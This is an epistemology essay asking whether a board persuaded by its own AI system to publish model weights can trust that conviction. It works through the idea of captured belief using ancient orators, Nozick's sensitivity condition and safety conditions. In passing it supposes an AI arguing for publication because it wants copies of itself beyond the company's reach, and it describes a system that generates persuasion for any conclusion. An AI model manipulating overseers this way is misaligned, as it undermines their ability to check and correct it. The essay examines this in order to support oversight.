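# Could the same persuader have convinced me of the opposite? A test for captured belief

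## What is the test, and where does the idea come from?

A listener who has been persuaded of something can ask whether the same speaker could have persuaded them of the opposite. If so, the belief looks suspect, because the speaker's skill may explain why the listener holds it, whether or not it is true. Philosophers and statesmen once had this worry about orators. It now applies to people who oversee AI systems, because they may have to judge arguments made by a system that reasons better than they do.

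Suppose the nine directors of an AI company must decide whether to publish the weights of its newest model, the numbers anyone needs to run it. They can't undo publication, because they can't recall the copies other people make. The company's most capable AI system argues for publishing. Over two weeks it answers the directors' objections one by one, and some of its answers rest on analyses that no director can check. Five of the nine were opposed at first, but by the end all nine are sure enough that publishing is right to vote for it. Before the vote, one director asks whether they would all be just as sure that publishing was wrong if the system had spent the same two weeks arguing against it.

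Her question is the test. Suppose a person or AI system argues for a claim, and someone comes to believe it as a result, firmly enough to act on it. Under the test, that conviction is not evidence for the claim if the same persuader, or an equally skilled one, could have convinced them of the opposite instead.

1. The persuader argued for a claim, and the listener came away convinced of it.
2. The same persuader, or an equally skilled one, could have argued for the opposite claim and left the listener convinced of that.
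3. So the listener would have ended up convinced of whatever the persuader chose to argue, whether or not it was true.
4. Something that would have happened whether or not a claim is true is no evidence for the claim.
5. So the listener's conviction is no evidence for the claim.

Philosophers say that the belief in such a case is not sensitive (the listener would hold it even if it were false) or not safe (the listener could easily have formed a false belief in the same way). In terms of probability, the same problem is that the conviction has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that it is equally probable whether the claim is true or false.

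None of this shows that publishing the weights would be a mistake. If the argument works, the directors should go by what they had reason to think before the system began to argue, plus anything they have since checked for themselves. If one director paid an outside laboratory to rerun a safety test, the result still counts, because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the system was.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what the persuader could have done to what would have happened. A good doctor could probably frighten a healthy patient into surgery, but she doesn't, so her patients are right to take her seriously when she says they need an operation.

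### Being captured and being corrected

The director fears capture, in which an overseer's convictions follow what the persuader argues for rather than what is true. People also call a regulator captured when it has come to serve the industry it regulates. Here the word concerns only belief, and a captured director may have nothing to gain from the outcome.

Deferring to someone who knows more is usually sensible, but it can be hard to tell from capture. In both cases a listener starts with one view, hears reasons, and ends up agreeing with the speaker, and the two probably feel much alike to the listener. The difference shows only over many claims. Suppose an adviser argues for ten claims, five true and five false, without telling the listeners which are which. A listener who can follow the reasoning well enough to be corrected by it will accept the true claims and resist most of the false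 ones, because the case for a false claim has a gap or conflicts with something she already knows. A captured listener will accept all ten. Both listeners accept the true claims, so nobody can detect capture by examining a single correct belief.

Most real listeners would fall in between, accepting the true claims and two or three of the false ones, so capture is a matter of degree.

Capture therefore doesn't require a dishonest persuader. If an AI system argues well but makes an honest error in its risk analysis, a captured board will make the same error. Capture doesn't require false beliefs either. If the system were right about everything, the captured board would be too. But the board would no longer serve its purpose, which is to catch bad proposals, because it would have approved those just as readily.

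### Carneades in Rome

The best-known ancient example of a speaker who could take either side is Carneades, head of the Academy that Plato had founded in Athens, which had by then turned to scepticism. In 155 BC the Athenians sent him to Rome with two other philosophers to plead for release from a fine of five hundred talents. The main account of his speeches there is in *The Divine Institutes* by Lactantius, a Christian who wrote more than four centuries later. Carneades spoke at length in praise of justice, before an audience that included Cato the Censor, a stern defender of Roman custom, and the next day he refuted his own argument. Lactantius adds that Carneades did this habitually, as practice for refuting any claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats the two speeches as an example of the Academy's practice of arguing both sides of a question.

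Cato's reaction comes close to the test. According to the elder Pliny, he advised the Romans to send the envoys away as soon as possible, because while Carneades was speaking it was hard to tell where the truth lay. He judged that listening to such a man was no way to find anything out, and he did not try to refute him. In the *Life of Cato the Elder*, Plutarch reports his complaint that the envoys "could easily persuade the people to what they pleased", which could also describe capture. But Plutarch attributes the complaint to other motives, chiefly contempt for philosophy and a fear that young Romans would come to prefer the glory of speaking well to the glory of arms. Cato's remedy was also to get rid of the persuader, and a board that did the same with an AI system would lose the analysis it needs.

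Historians accept that the embassy took place but are much less sure about the speeches. Mas (2020), in *La embajada del 155 a. C.*, thinks it very likely that Carneades gave some display of oratory in Rome, but counts only three sources for the pair of speeches on justice: Lactantius, Quintilian and Cicero, with a letter of Jerome as a possible fourth. Quintilian, in his handbook for orators, *Institutio Oratoria*, writes only that Carneades "is said" to have argued against justice as vigorously as he had argued for it the day before. In Cicero's *Republic*, a dialogue, a Roman named Philus delivers the attack on justice and says he is modeling it on Carneades' second speech. Mas points out that Philus refers to some events that Carneades could not have known about in 155. The classicist J. G. F. Powell goes further and treats the public lectures as Cicero's invention. Goh (2018), in *Scepticism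 at the Birth of Satire*, grants that this is possible but finds it plausible that stories of Carneades speaking for and against began to circulate soon after the visit.

Even if the story is true, it is not quite an example of what the test describes. Lactantius and Quintilian report that Carneades could argue both sides, but neither mentions a listener who believed in justice one evening and gave it up the next. A speaker can argue both sides well and still convince an audience of only one, or neither.

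Lactantius says the second speech came so easily because the philosophers who defended justice did not know what it was. He was biased, since he wanted to show that only Christians knew. But his theology isn't needed for the more general point that a speaker can push people either way most easily on subjects they know little about.

### Velikovsky and the any-conclusion system

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reached the same idea through his own experience, and unlike the Roman story, his includes a listener who really did change his mind each time. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, he recalls reading pseudohistory when he was young, in particular *Ages in Chaos* by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient Near East. The book seemed so plainly right that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals,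 and they seemed so devastating that he couldn't see how he had ever believed Velikovsky. When he read the replies to the rebuttals, he believed Velikovsky again, and he went back and forth for several more rounds.

Alexander escaped this by reading other cranks, not because the scholarly consensus was clearer. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and others to a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each case looked nearly proven, but they could not all be true. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and chose to accept what archaeology professors believe. He says that if someone now brings him a brilliant argument that the Early Bronze Age was nothing like the textbook version, he will agree that it makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind.

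He gives the reasoning behind the test in a parenthesis. If he knows that a false argument sounds just as convincing as a true one, then "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way", and he should stick with what he thought before.

The important words are "if I know". Alexander did know, or had very good grounds to think so, because he had been convinced of several theories that contradicted one another. The nine directors have heard one case on one question and been convinced by it, so they can only imagine being convinced of the opposite. Alexander's trouble also came more from himself and the subject than from any one author, since many different writers could convince him. A listener may therefore be open to capture on one subject and quite safe on another, so it is no use asking whether a persuader could have convinced people of the opposite without saying which people,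 and about what.

Alexander does not recommend that everyone always ignore arguments. He trusts his own reason in most matters and makes an exception for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks people who never learn to dismiss a good argument are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only people who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. If a board applied the Slate Star Codex policy to every argument from its AI system, the system could not capture the board, but the board could not learn anything from the system's arguments either. If the system had detected a real danger, the directors would ignore its warning.

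Velikovsky and his rivals each argued for one theory, and presumably most of them believed it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a good deal about the risks of AI, imagined a persuader with no theory of its own. A user would enter any conclusion, including a moral one, and a target audience, and the system would return the arguments for it that the audience would find most convincing. Dai feared that once such a system existed, nobody could join a discussion, online or in person, without risking that someone would hijack their values.

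Such a system is given a conclusion and then picks reasons for their effect on the audience, so changing one entry is enough to make it argue the opposite. The audience can therefore learn something from a persuasive case about the system's skill and what its user wants, but perhaps nothing about the world. However, the most convincing case for a falsehood might still be much weaker than the most convincing case for a truth. For example, however clever the system is, it may fail to convince people that a table is two metres long if the table is shorter and they have a tape measure.

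An AI adviser to a board is probably something between Dai's system and an honest expert. A chatbot will write a case for either side on request, but the case it makes when nobody has told it which side to take may still depend on the results of its analysis.

### Three questions

Whether the director's question should stop the vote depends first on whether the inference is sound. A persuader's mere ability to convince people of the opposite might discredit a conviction, or the conviction might keep its worth as long as the persuader doesn't use that ability, like a doctor who could frighten her patients but doesn't. Careful thinking can make a lot of progress on this question, and experiments on persuasion can't settle it alone.

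Researchers can measure how symmetrical real persuaders are by having AI systems argue for claims that the researchers, but not the listeners, know to be true or false. An AI system may convince people of false claims as often as true ones, or it may do better with true claims, either because true cases are easier to make or because listeners catch some of the false ones. The size of that advantage determines how strongly being convinced counts as evidence that a claim is true.

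The nine directors cannot go back to the start of the fortnight, with their minds as they were then, and hear the system argue the other way. Asking themselves whether the opposite case would have convinced them is a poor substitute, because a captured director would presumably feel as sure of her independence as she does of the case for publishing. Someone would have to estimate what they would have come to believe, using other people's responses to the opposite case or a model of the directors themselves.

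## Is a belief sensitive or safe if its persuader could have produced the opposite one?

The director asked what the AI system could have made her colleagues believe. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, use sensitivity and safety conditions to separate knowledge from beliefs that are true only by luck. The board's problem is similar, since a captured board that votes the right way has been lucky. The conditions may also matter for doubt in general. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2020) propose in *Modal Security* that evidence undermines a belief, as opposed to contradicting it, only if it gives some reason to think the belief is insensitive or unsafe.

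### What the listener would have believed otherwise

Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman stated versions of the sensitivity condition in the 1970s, as Becker and Black note in introducing a volume on it, but people associate it most with Robert Nozick's book *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of the book's argument, gives four conditions that a person must meet to know a claim:

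1. The claim is true.
2. She believes it.
3. If the claim were false, she would not believe it.
4. If the claim were true, she would believe it.

Condition 3 is sensitivity. Suppose a woman looks at the tree in her garden. Her belief that there is a tree meets this condition, because if nobody had planted one, she would see a bare lawn and not believe there was a tree. A clever enough hologram could fool her, but sensitivity depends only on what would have happened if there were no tree, and in that case there would have been no hologram.

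Nozick's condition 4 requires that she would still believe the claim if things had gone a little differently while it stayed true, so actually believing a true claim isn't enough to meet it. His example is a man floating in a tank while psychologists stimulate his brain to make him believe, correctly, that this is happening to him. The man meets condition 3, because outside the tank he would never have believed this. But the psychologists could have given him any other belief, including that he was not in a tank, and he would have held that one instead. So he fails condition 4, and Nozick says he doesn't know that he is in a tank.

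The psychologists are perfectly skilled persuaders who might have given him the contrary belief. So in Nozick's theory the director's worry falls first under condition 4. Suppose that publishing the weights is right. If the system had argued against publishing, publishing would still have been right, and the board would have believed something false. Sensitivity concerns a different situation, in which publishing is wrong and the system argues for it anyway. A persuader might succeed in one of these situations and fail in the other. For example, a doctor who could frighten a healthy patient into surgery may be unable to persuade a patient in agony that nothing is wrong with him.

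Nozick also had to take into account how a person forms her belief. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill or dead, the family would tell her he was well, to spare her, and she would believe them. She knows he is well when she is looking at him, even though she would also believe it if it were false. *Is Knowledge Safe?* (Baumann 2008) states the revised condition: if the claim were false and she used the same method to settle the question, she would not come to believe it by that method. The grandmother's belief meets this condition because looking at the boy is a different method from listening to the family.

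### How easily the listener could have been wrong

Safety is a more recent condition than sensitivity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* names Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard as its main defenders, each of whom words it differently.

In Sosa's version, a person's belief is safe when she would hold it only if it were true. Bertrand Russell's stopped clock is an example of how a belief can fail this test. A man looks at a clock at noon and believes it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. He is right, but he could easily have looked a few minutes sooner and wrongly believed it was noon.

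Safety and sensitivity are different conditions, even though they look like contrapositives of each other. An ordinary if-then statement is equivalent to its contrapositive, but a statement about what would have happened need not be. Perhaps Olga would still have gone to the party if Boris had gone. It doesn't follow that Boris would have stayed at home if Olga had, since he may have stayed away only to avoid her. Similarly, a belief can be safe, meaning that a person would hold it only if it were true, without being sensitive, because she would still hold it in the remote event that it was false.

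Williamson's condition is that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. His example is a person who looks at a tree and judges its height to the exact inch. Even if he is right, he doesn't know the height, because he would have made the same judgement if the tree had been an inch taller. Williamson doesn't offer the condition as a way to identify knowledge, because he thinks that deciding which cases are similar enough depends partly on deciding who knows.

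Pritchard started from an analysis of luck. If a sniper misses you by a centimetre, you are luckier than if he misses by a metre, because less would have had to change for the bullet to hit. So for a belief to be safe, Pritchard allows no errors in the situations closest to the actual one but tolerates a few in those somewhat further off. By this standard, a traveller who reads her platform from the station board could have a safe belief even if the board is rarely wrong, provided it wasn't close to being wrong today. Williamson tolerates no close errors, so to call her belief safe he would have to say that the board's rare failures are not close.

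### Four persuaders and a bridge

Suppose a town council must decide whether to let forty-tonne lorries cross an old bridge, which can carry them. None of the councillors can read a structural calculation, and each of four persuaders is skilled enough to convince them of either answer. A structural engineer measures the bridge and argues only for what she finds. An advocate argues for allowing the lorries because she works for a haulage firm that wants the shorter route. A debater argues whichever side a coin toss assigns him, and this time he is assigned to argue for the lorries. A landowner wants the traffic for his petrol station on the far bank, and what he tells the council happens to be true.

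Whichever of them speaks, the councillors end up believing that the bridge will hold.

| Persuader | If the bridge had been too weak | Sensitive? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who argues only for what she finds | She would have found the weakness and argued against the lorries | Yes | Yes |
| Advocate who works for the haulage firm | She would have argued for the lorries anyway | No | Yes, if the bridge is much stronger than it needs to be |
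| Debater whose side a coin decided | The coin would have landed the same way | No | No, because the coin could easily have landed the other way |
| Landowner who wants the traffic | He would have wanted it anyway | No | Only if the bridge is much stronger than it needs to be and his interests could not easily have been different |

The last column counts any false belief that the councillors could easily have reached, including the belief that the bridge would fall. Under Sosa's wording, which counts only errors about the claim they actually believe, the debater's audience would also pass if the bridge were strong enough.

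All four persuaders could have convinced the council of the opposite, so that ability can't explain why the verdicts differ. The difference depends on what each would have done if the bridge had been weak. The advocate and the landowner fail on sensitivity because they would never have argued the other side, however weak the bridge was. The engineer passes because she would have argued the other side if the bridge had been weak. A council that distrusted everyone who might have convinced it of the opposite would therefore distrust her for fitting her argument to the bridge's condition, even though that habit makes her worth hearing.

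The engineer's honesty isn't enough, though. If her instruments are accurate only to within five tonnes and the bridge passes by only one, she is like Williamson's man with the tree. A slightly weaker bridge would have given her the same readings, and she would have sincerely said the same thing.

Having a goal doesn't always make a persuader unreliable either. The landowner would want to know whether the bridge was sound if he thought a lorry full of his customers' petrol falling into the river would ruin him. What he said might then follow the facts as closely as what the engineer said. An AI system that wanted people to trust it could have a similar reason to argue only for truths, but only on questions where they might later find out that it had argued for something false. That wouldn't help with questions the board can't check.

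The nine directors can't tell from the talk alone which of the four they have been listening to. The system is like the engineer if it favoured publishing because of its analysis and would have argued against it had the analysis come out the other way. It is like the advocate if an executive told it to make the case, and like the landowner if it wanted copies of itself to run where the company couldn't reach them. A director would do better to ask what the system would have argued if publishing had been a mistake.

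### The paid advocate who is right

The councillors' belief, which they got from the haulage firm's advocate, can be safe without being sensitive. Suppose Victorian engineers built the bridge for coal trains, so that it could bear ten times the weight of a lorry. The belief is insensitive, because she would have convinced the councillors even if the bridge had been weak. But as long as the firm was never going to pay her to argue against it, the belief is safe on all three versions of safety, because the bridge could not easily have been weak and so the councillors could not easily have been wrong.

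The councillors ran no risk of a mistake, which is mostly what a town wants from its council, but they contributed nothing to avoiding one. *Global Safety*, a paper about repairing the safety condition, discusses a similar case from the philosopher John Greco. Fred, who is colourblind, looks at a frog and rightly believes that it is green. Because of their evolutionary history, all the frogs in the area are bound to be green, so his belief could not easily have been false. That makes it safe, but Fred can't tell green from red and clearly doesn't know the frog's colour. Likewise, the councillors can't tell a strong bridge from a weak one, and they are right about this bridge only because of the people who built it. Zalabardo (2016) also holds that some safe but insensitive beliefs should not count as knowledge.

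Using sensitivity alone, without safety, would err in the other direction by being too strict. In Sosa's example, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats and believes a moment later that it is in the basement. The chute is well maintained and has never failed, so surely he knows where the bag is. But his belief isn't sensitive, because if the bag weren't in the basement, it would have snagged on the way down, and Ernie would still believe it had arrived.

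Defenders of sensitivity have replied that the bag might have failed to arrive for other reasons. If the chute had been closed for maintenance, for example, Ernie would not have believed that the bag was in the basement. Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, answers that Ernie never sees the bag go down in those situations, so he isn't using the same method. This seems right. Another reply, which Zhao credits to Kelly Becker and Sherrilyn Roush, is that Ernie knows only that the bag is very likely in the basement.

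Most beliefs based on advice are like Ernie's. The engineer might miss a hidden flaw that one bridge in a million has, and if this bridge had been weak for that reason, she would still have said it was sound. Strictly, then, her listeners' belief might be insensitive too. Predictions such as "publishing the weights will do no serious harm" will nearly always be insensitive in this way, however good the adviser. A board can easily accept Becker and Roush's reply, because directors can vote on the basis that harm is very unlikely. The engineer is also very different from the firm's advocate, because she would mislead the council if the bridge had a flaw that nobody could find, while the advocate would mislead it even if the bridge had a crack that anyone could see from the riverbank.

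### Mathematics and morality

Some claims could not have been false. If 2,021 isn't a prime number, there is no possible situation in which it is, and so none in which to check what someone would have believed. Under the usual theory of conditionals, a conditional is automatically true if its "if" part is impossible. So, as Blome-Tillmann writes in *Sensitivity Actually*, "beliefs in necessary truths are sensitive by default". Nozick accepted that his condition could not apply to them. Sosa's version of safety has the same problem, because a belief that can't be false is never false in a nearby situation.

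But people can be lucky about arithmetic. In *Global Safety*, Paige uses her calculator to work out 12 × 13. It shows 156, which is right, but only by chance, because the calculator is broken and gives random answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. He ends up believing the first equation, which is true, but he still doesn't know that it is.

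Suppose that a brilliant tutor tosses a coin to decide whether to teach a pupil that 2,021 is prime or that it isn't. The toss leads him to teach the truth, that it isn't prime, and she believes him. Her belief is sensitive by default and safe in Sosa's sense, though she would have been equally sure of the opposite if the coin had landed the other way.

Something similar may hold for morality. On many views, if a basic moral principle is true at all, it is true in every possible situation. Wei Dai's system for arguing any conclusion would then give people sensitive moral beliefs whenever its user happened to enter a correct principle, which is absurd. Part of the directors' question is of this kind, because whether a company may accept a small risk of many deaths for a large benefit to others perhaps doesn't depend on facts that might have been different, as whether published weights would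 help criminals does.

Philosophers usually fix safety here by counting false beliefs in other claims. Pritchard counts every false belief the person could easily have formed on the same basis. Paige's belief is then unsafe, because the broken calculator could easily have shown her that 12 × 13 was 146. Williamson counts only false beliefs in claims close to the original, formed on a basis close to the original basis. *Global Safety* objects that he never explains what makes two claims close. If two claims are close when small changes to the world could make one true in place of the other, then no false equation is close to a true one, and Paige's lucky belief is safe.

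*Global Safety* proposes taking into account the false beliefs that a person could easily have reached in the same inquiry, using the same competent method. This suits the directors' case well, because they are inquiring into whether to publish and could have ended up with the contrary conviction. A claim and its opposite can't both be true, so a listener who could easily have ended up believing either one came close to a false belief, even if the claim she believes could not have been false.

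After this repair, the difference between what a persuader could do and what she would do still matters. A mathematician who teaches only what she has proved could talk her pupil into believing that 2,021 is prime if she wanted to. But she wouldn't, and she could not easily have taught the pupil some other false result instead of the true one, so the pupil's belief in the true result is safe.

### What counts as the same method?

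Everything so far has relied on the phrase "the same method", but there are many ways to describe how a person came to believe something. In 1998 Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued that anyone who explains knowledge by the reliability of methods must supply a rule that picks out the one description that counts in each case. This well-known objection is called the generality problem.

Whether a persuader could have led someone to the opposite belief depends on how we describe the method she used to form it. Suppose the tutor convinces his pupil that 2,021 isn't prime by pointing out that it is 43 × 47, and she multiplies the numbers herself. If her method is checking that multiplication, it could never have led her to the opposite belief, because no correct calculation shows that 2,021 is prime. To convince her of that, the tutor would have had to cheat, say by showing that 2, 3, 5, 7 and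 11 don't divide it and claiming that this was enough. If her method is believing whatever the tutor makes convincing, it might have led her to any belief. The same goes for a director who could describe her method either as following the system's analysis of the safety tests or as trusting whatever the system makes convincing.

Nozick thought that two methods differ only if the person using them can tell them apart. By that standard, a pupil who can't tell a real proof from a fake one uses the same method in both cases. Williamson and Pritchard reject this requirement. Williamson divides methods so finely that judging that you are drinking pure water has a different basis when the glass is clean than when someone has laced it with a tasteless poison. Pritchard points out that people are often wrong about which method they are using. Such mistakes seem particularly likely after two weeks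 of expert persuasion. A director may sincerely say that the risk analysis convinced her when she was actually convinced by how patiently the system answered her.

Baumann argues that neither way of dividing methods saves the safety condition. His example is bank robbers who wear masks of each other's faces, but the argument also applies to persuaders. If we describe the method by how things seem to the listener, a sound argument and a well-made fake count as the same method whenever she can't tell them apart. If we describe it by how things really are, it is hard to find any difference between the two methods except that one led to a true belief and the other to a false one. The safety condition then becomes trivial to satisfy. A board could say that its method was trusting the system's sound arguments, which never go wrong, and no board would ever count as captured.

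For an overseer, what she would have noticed is a better guide than either description. The pupil who can multiply would have objected if the tutor had said that 43 × 49 was 2,021, so she has some claim to be following the proof. If the director would have accepted the risk analysis with a fatal error in the fourth step, she wasn't following it, even if she believes she was. This doesn't solve the generality problem for every kind of knowledge, and Alfano, in *Sensitivity theory and the individuation of belief-formation methods*, thinks that sensitivity theory has a fatal defect once its conditions are spelled out. But a board could find out whether a director would have noticed such an error.

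The description of the method must also allow for the persuader to have argued the other side. Suppose the councillors' method is "hearing the engineer argue that the bridge will hold". If the bridge were weak and they used the same method, she would still argue that it will hold and they would still believe her, so even the honest engineer fails the test. Melchior (2021) reports a problem of this kind that Steven Luper raised in 1984. Some methods can indicate that a claim is true but never that it is false, and on Nozick's account nobody can gain knowledge by such methods, although intuitively people can. The councillors' method should therefore be something like "hearing the engineer on whether the bridge will hold", which allows her to say no.

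The question is harder to answer when the persuader might not have turned up at all. Suppose the haulage firm paid for a private survey before it hired its advocate, and would have dropped the idea if the survey had found a weakness. If the bridge were weak, no advocate would have come, so the councillors would not have believed her. But if the bridge were weak and she came anyway, they would have believed her. Philosophers disagree about which of these situations to imagine, and Zhao finds that neither works every time. Requiring the person to use the same method rules out Ernie's knowledge about the rubbish. Allowing a different method lets in the lucky belief of a grandmother whose eyesight is too poor to tell a sick boy from a healthy one. Her belief passes because, if he were ill, the family would have told her he was well and she would not have seen him.

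In the council's case, the two answers seem to concern different pieces of evidence. The firm's decision to hire anyone is a good sign about the bridge if the councillors know about the survey, but the advocate's eloquence gives them no further evidence.

### The same persuader or an equally skilled one?

The director's test allows a second, equally skilled persuader to argue the other side, which makes the test much easier to fail. The honest engineer would not have argued that the bridge was weak, but someone equally skilled surely would. If that were enough to fail the test, no belief anyone got from an expert would pass.

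In Nozick's treatment of fake barns, Henry drives through the countryside, sees a barn and believes that it is one. If the district is full of papier-mâché barns that would fool him, he doesn't know it is a barn, even if this one is real. If the papier-mâché barns are all in another country, he may well know. Similarly, equally skilled opponents undermine the council's knowledge only if one of them was likely to reach the council.

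The possibility of being persuaded of the opposite is sometimes close enough to prevent a true belief from being knowledge. Nozick borrows a case from Gilbert Harman in which a dictator dies and the newspapers report it in their first edition. Then every paper and broadcaster falsely denies it, and everybody who hears the denial either believes it or no longer knows what to think. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. Neither the first report nor his reason for believing it was at fault, but Nozick says that he doesn't know the dictator is dead, because he would have believed the denials around him if they had reached him.

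It also matters whether the listener can tell reliable persuaders from unreliable ones. According to a review of Sanford Goldberg's *Anti-Individualism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Goldberg holds that to learn something from another person's word, the speaker must be reliable, and the hearer must understand what she says and be able to pick out reliable speakers. If the councillors would have believed the landowner as readily as the engineer, they fail the last condition, even if they were lucky enough to meet the engineer.

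Counting every near miss against a belief would go too far, however. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh's counterexample to safety is a man drinking a glass of pure water beside someone who has just won the lottery. Had she lost, she would have put a tasteless poison in his glass out of spite, and she very nearly did lose. He seems to know that he is drinking pure water, though he could easily have been wrong. Similarly, suppose the haulage firm meant to bribe the engineer, and only a delayed bank transfer prevented it. She never heard about the bribe and gave the council her honest findings. It would be odd to say that the councillors learned nothing from her because she was nearly bribed.

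Williamson answers that the poisoned glass differs too much from the clean one to count as a close case, and he could say the same of the bribed engineer and the honest one. *Global Safety* replies that a papier-mâché barn then seems to differ at least as much from a real one, so Henry would know that he sees a barn after all. Williamson can tolerate this objection because he uses his judgement about who knows to help decide which cases are close. A council or board can't use that answer, because it is still trying to find out whether to trust its adviser. It would have to ask how the adviser came to take her side and how many other people could have changed which side she took.

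That question is harder to settle about an AI system than about an engineer. Somebody who wants an equally skilled engineer to argue the other way must find her and persuade or pay her, whereas a user may need to change only one line of an AI system's instructions. An equally skilled opponent is then always available, but whether the directors came close to hearing the opposite case depends on who wrote the instructions and why.

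## Does the mere possibility of an equally good opposite case undermine a belief?

One objection to the test is that it proves too much. If every belief fails it, it can't pick out the ones that come from capture. Perhaps a clever enough system could convince one of the nine directors that 2 + 2 = 5, though it might need months and a false proof in which she could find no mistake. Her belief that 2 + 2 = 4 would then fail the test, as would her beliefs that smoking causes lung cancer and that she has a sister. Even her belief that the test is a good one would fail, since the system could talk her out of that too.

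The problem gets worse as persuaders improve. Suppose the company installs a far more persuasive system on Monday night but does not switch it on. By Tuesday the directors could apparently no longer trust their belief about smoking, although their minds, the medical evidence and the effects of smoking have not changed. They would also have to give up the outside laboratory's safety results, which were supposed to count however persuasive the system was.

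Limiting the test to convictions that the persuader produced is right but not enough. This excludes the director's belief that smoking causes cancer, which the system could overturn but didn't teach her. But people learn most of what they know as children, from parents and teachers whom they would have believed about almost anything. The director's first teacher produced her beliefs about arithmetic and animals and could instead have taught her that 2 + 2 = 5 or that whales are fish, yet children do learn things at school. So the test also needs a stronger condition than "could".

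### Arguments that nobody has made

Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician of about the second century AD, thought the mere possibility of an equally good opposing argument was enough reason to withhold agreement. His *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, the fullest surviving account of ancient scepticism, describes how sceptics respond when someone presents an argument they can't refute. They answer that this argument already existed before the founder of the speaker's school was born, though nobody had noticed it. An argument for the opposite may exist in the same way now, so they should not yet agree, however strong the case seems.

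If Sextus is right, the directors should suspend judgement about publishing the weights, but they should also suspend judgement about smoking. He would have accepted this, because he thought sceptics could live by appearances, local customs and the skills of their trades without holding any opinions. A board can't quite do the same, since it has to vote, and not voting leaves the weights unpublished. His answer also applies equally to every argument, whether it comes from an unpersuasive intern or a superhuman persuader, so it doesn't help a director tell whether she has been captured or corrected.

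Sextus offers slightly more than a bare possibility, because he points out that people have found unexpected arguments before. How much this should worry anyone depends on how hard people have already looked for an opposing case. Tobacco companies spent decades and a great deal of money looking for a good case that smoking is harmless, and they didn't find one. Nobody has searched that hard for a case against publishing these weights.

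The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne imagines people who could have made the missing arguments. In *Counterfactual Philosophers* (2014), he argues that thinking about philosophers who could have been at work today, but aren't, can lead us to give up philosophical beliefs. Many able people chose other professions, and some philosophers died young. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Ballantyne present the argument at a conference and summarizes it in *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?* (2012). If a group of these people, using methods you accept, had examined your best arguments for a claim and told you their thoughts, you would very likely have a defeater, meaning a good reason to give the claim up. Ballantyne later extended this argument to controversial beliefs in general. According to the review of his book *Knowing Our Limits* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he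 holds that if devastating objections could easily have existed, we should be less confident unless we have some reason to discount them.

"Very likely" and "could easily" are much stronger than Sextus's "possible", and Ballantyne had to defend them at the talk. When someone objected that the imaginary philosophers might have found nothing, he replied only "be imaginative". To the objection that philosophers who shared our methods would have agreed with us, he replied that he doubted shared methods guarantee agreement. He allowed that someone might have a knockdown argument for her view, but said she would also need reasons to think it was one. Another objection was that the imaginary critics and supporters would cancel out. Pigliucci gives only an outline of the reply, which was to consider two sources that disagree about what you would have learned. Presumably Ballantyne meant that a person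 who hears such conflicting reports can't simply go on as before.

Pigliucci's response was "so what?" He argued that these philosophers don't exist and we can't know their arguments, so we can only keep answering real people's objections. Ballantyne told him that the aim was humility without outright scepticism. But a board with an AI adviser, unlike a philosopher, can ask for the opposite case, so directors who don't ask can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody could have supplied it.

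Pigliucci also compares philosophy with physics. A physicist who says that no good theory could do without quarks makes a strong claim but has a lot of data to support it. Data constrain philosophical positions much less, so it is much less plausible that philosophers have already found the best ones. This difference helps to separate the two cases. The evidence on smoking leaves almost no room for a good opposite case, and counting leaves none for the view that 2 + 2 = 5, so a persuader would have to deceive to argue for either. Whether a company should publish its weights depends on forecasts and on how to weigh harms against benefits, and an honest person could probably argue either side well.

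### The churchman in Peking

John Stuart Mill raised a similar worry about upbringing in *On Liberty* (1859). Most people, he wrote, rely on the opinions of their own party, church or class, and are never troubled that they came to rely on that group by accident. The same causes that make a man a churchman in London would have made him "a Buddhist or a Confucian in Pekin".

Sextus has to imagine an undiscovered argument, but the churchman doesn't, because Peking is full of real people whose surroundings made them Buddhists. Mill's comparison also explains why the schoolteacher example doesn't undermine belief in arithmetic. If a London child had grown up in Peking, she would have had a different religion but learned the same sums. Her teacher could have told her that 2 + 2 = 5, but teachers of different religions agree about addition, presumably because wrong sums soon cause trouble for anyone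 who counts sheep or money.

To make a similar comparison, the board would need to know what happens to other boards. If ten companies each had a persuasive system, and each board came to believe whatever its system argued, the directors would have as much reason to worry as the churchman. If all ten systems argued for the same answer, that would be somewhat reassuring, but less so than agreement among schoolteachers, because the systems might share training data and mistakes.

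Mill did not conclude that the churchman should give up his faith. He thought we are entitled to act on an opinion only if others are completely free to contradict and disprove it. During the fortnight, nobody with anything like the system's skill contradicted it. The directors were free to object, but that freedom does little good if they can't check the analyses.

### Possible errors and probable errors

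The political philosopher G. A. Cohen was in the churchman's position. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between sentences that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences whose truth depends on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard knew the same arguments but tended to reject the distinction. Cohen accepted it, and it disturbed him that he probably did so because he had gone to Oxford.

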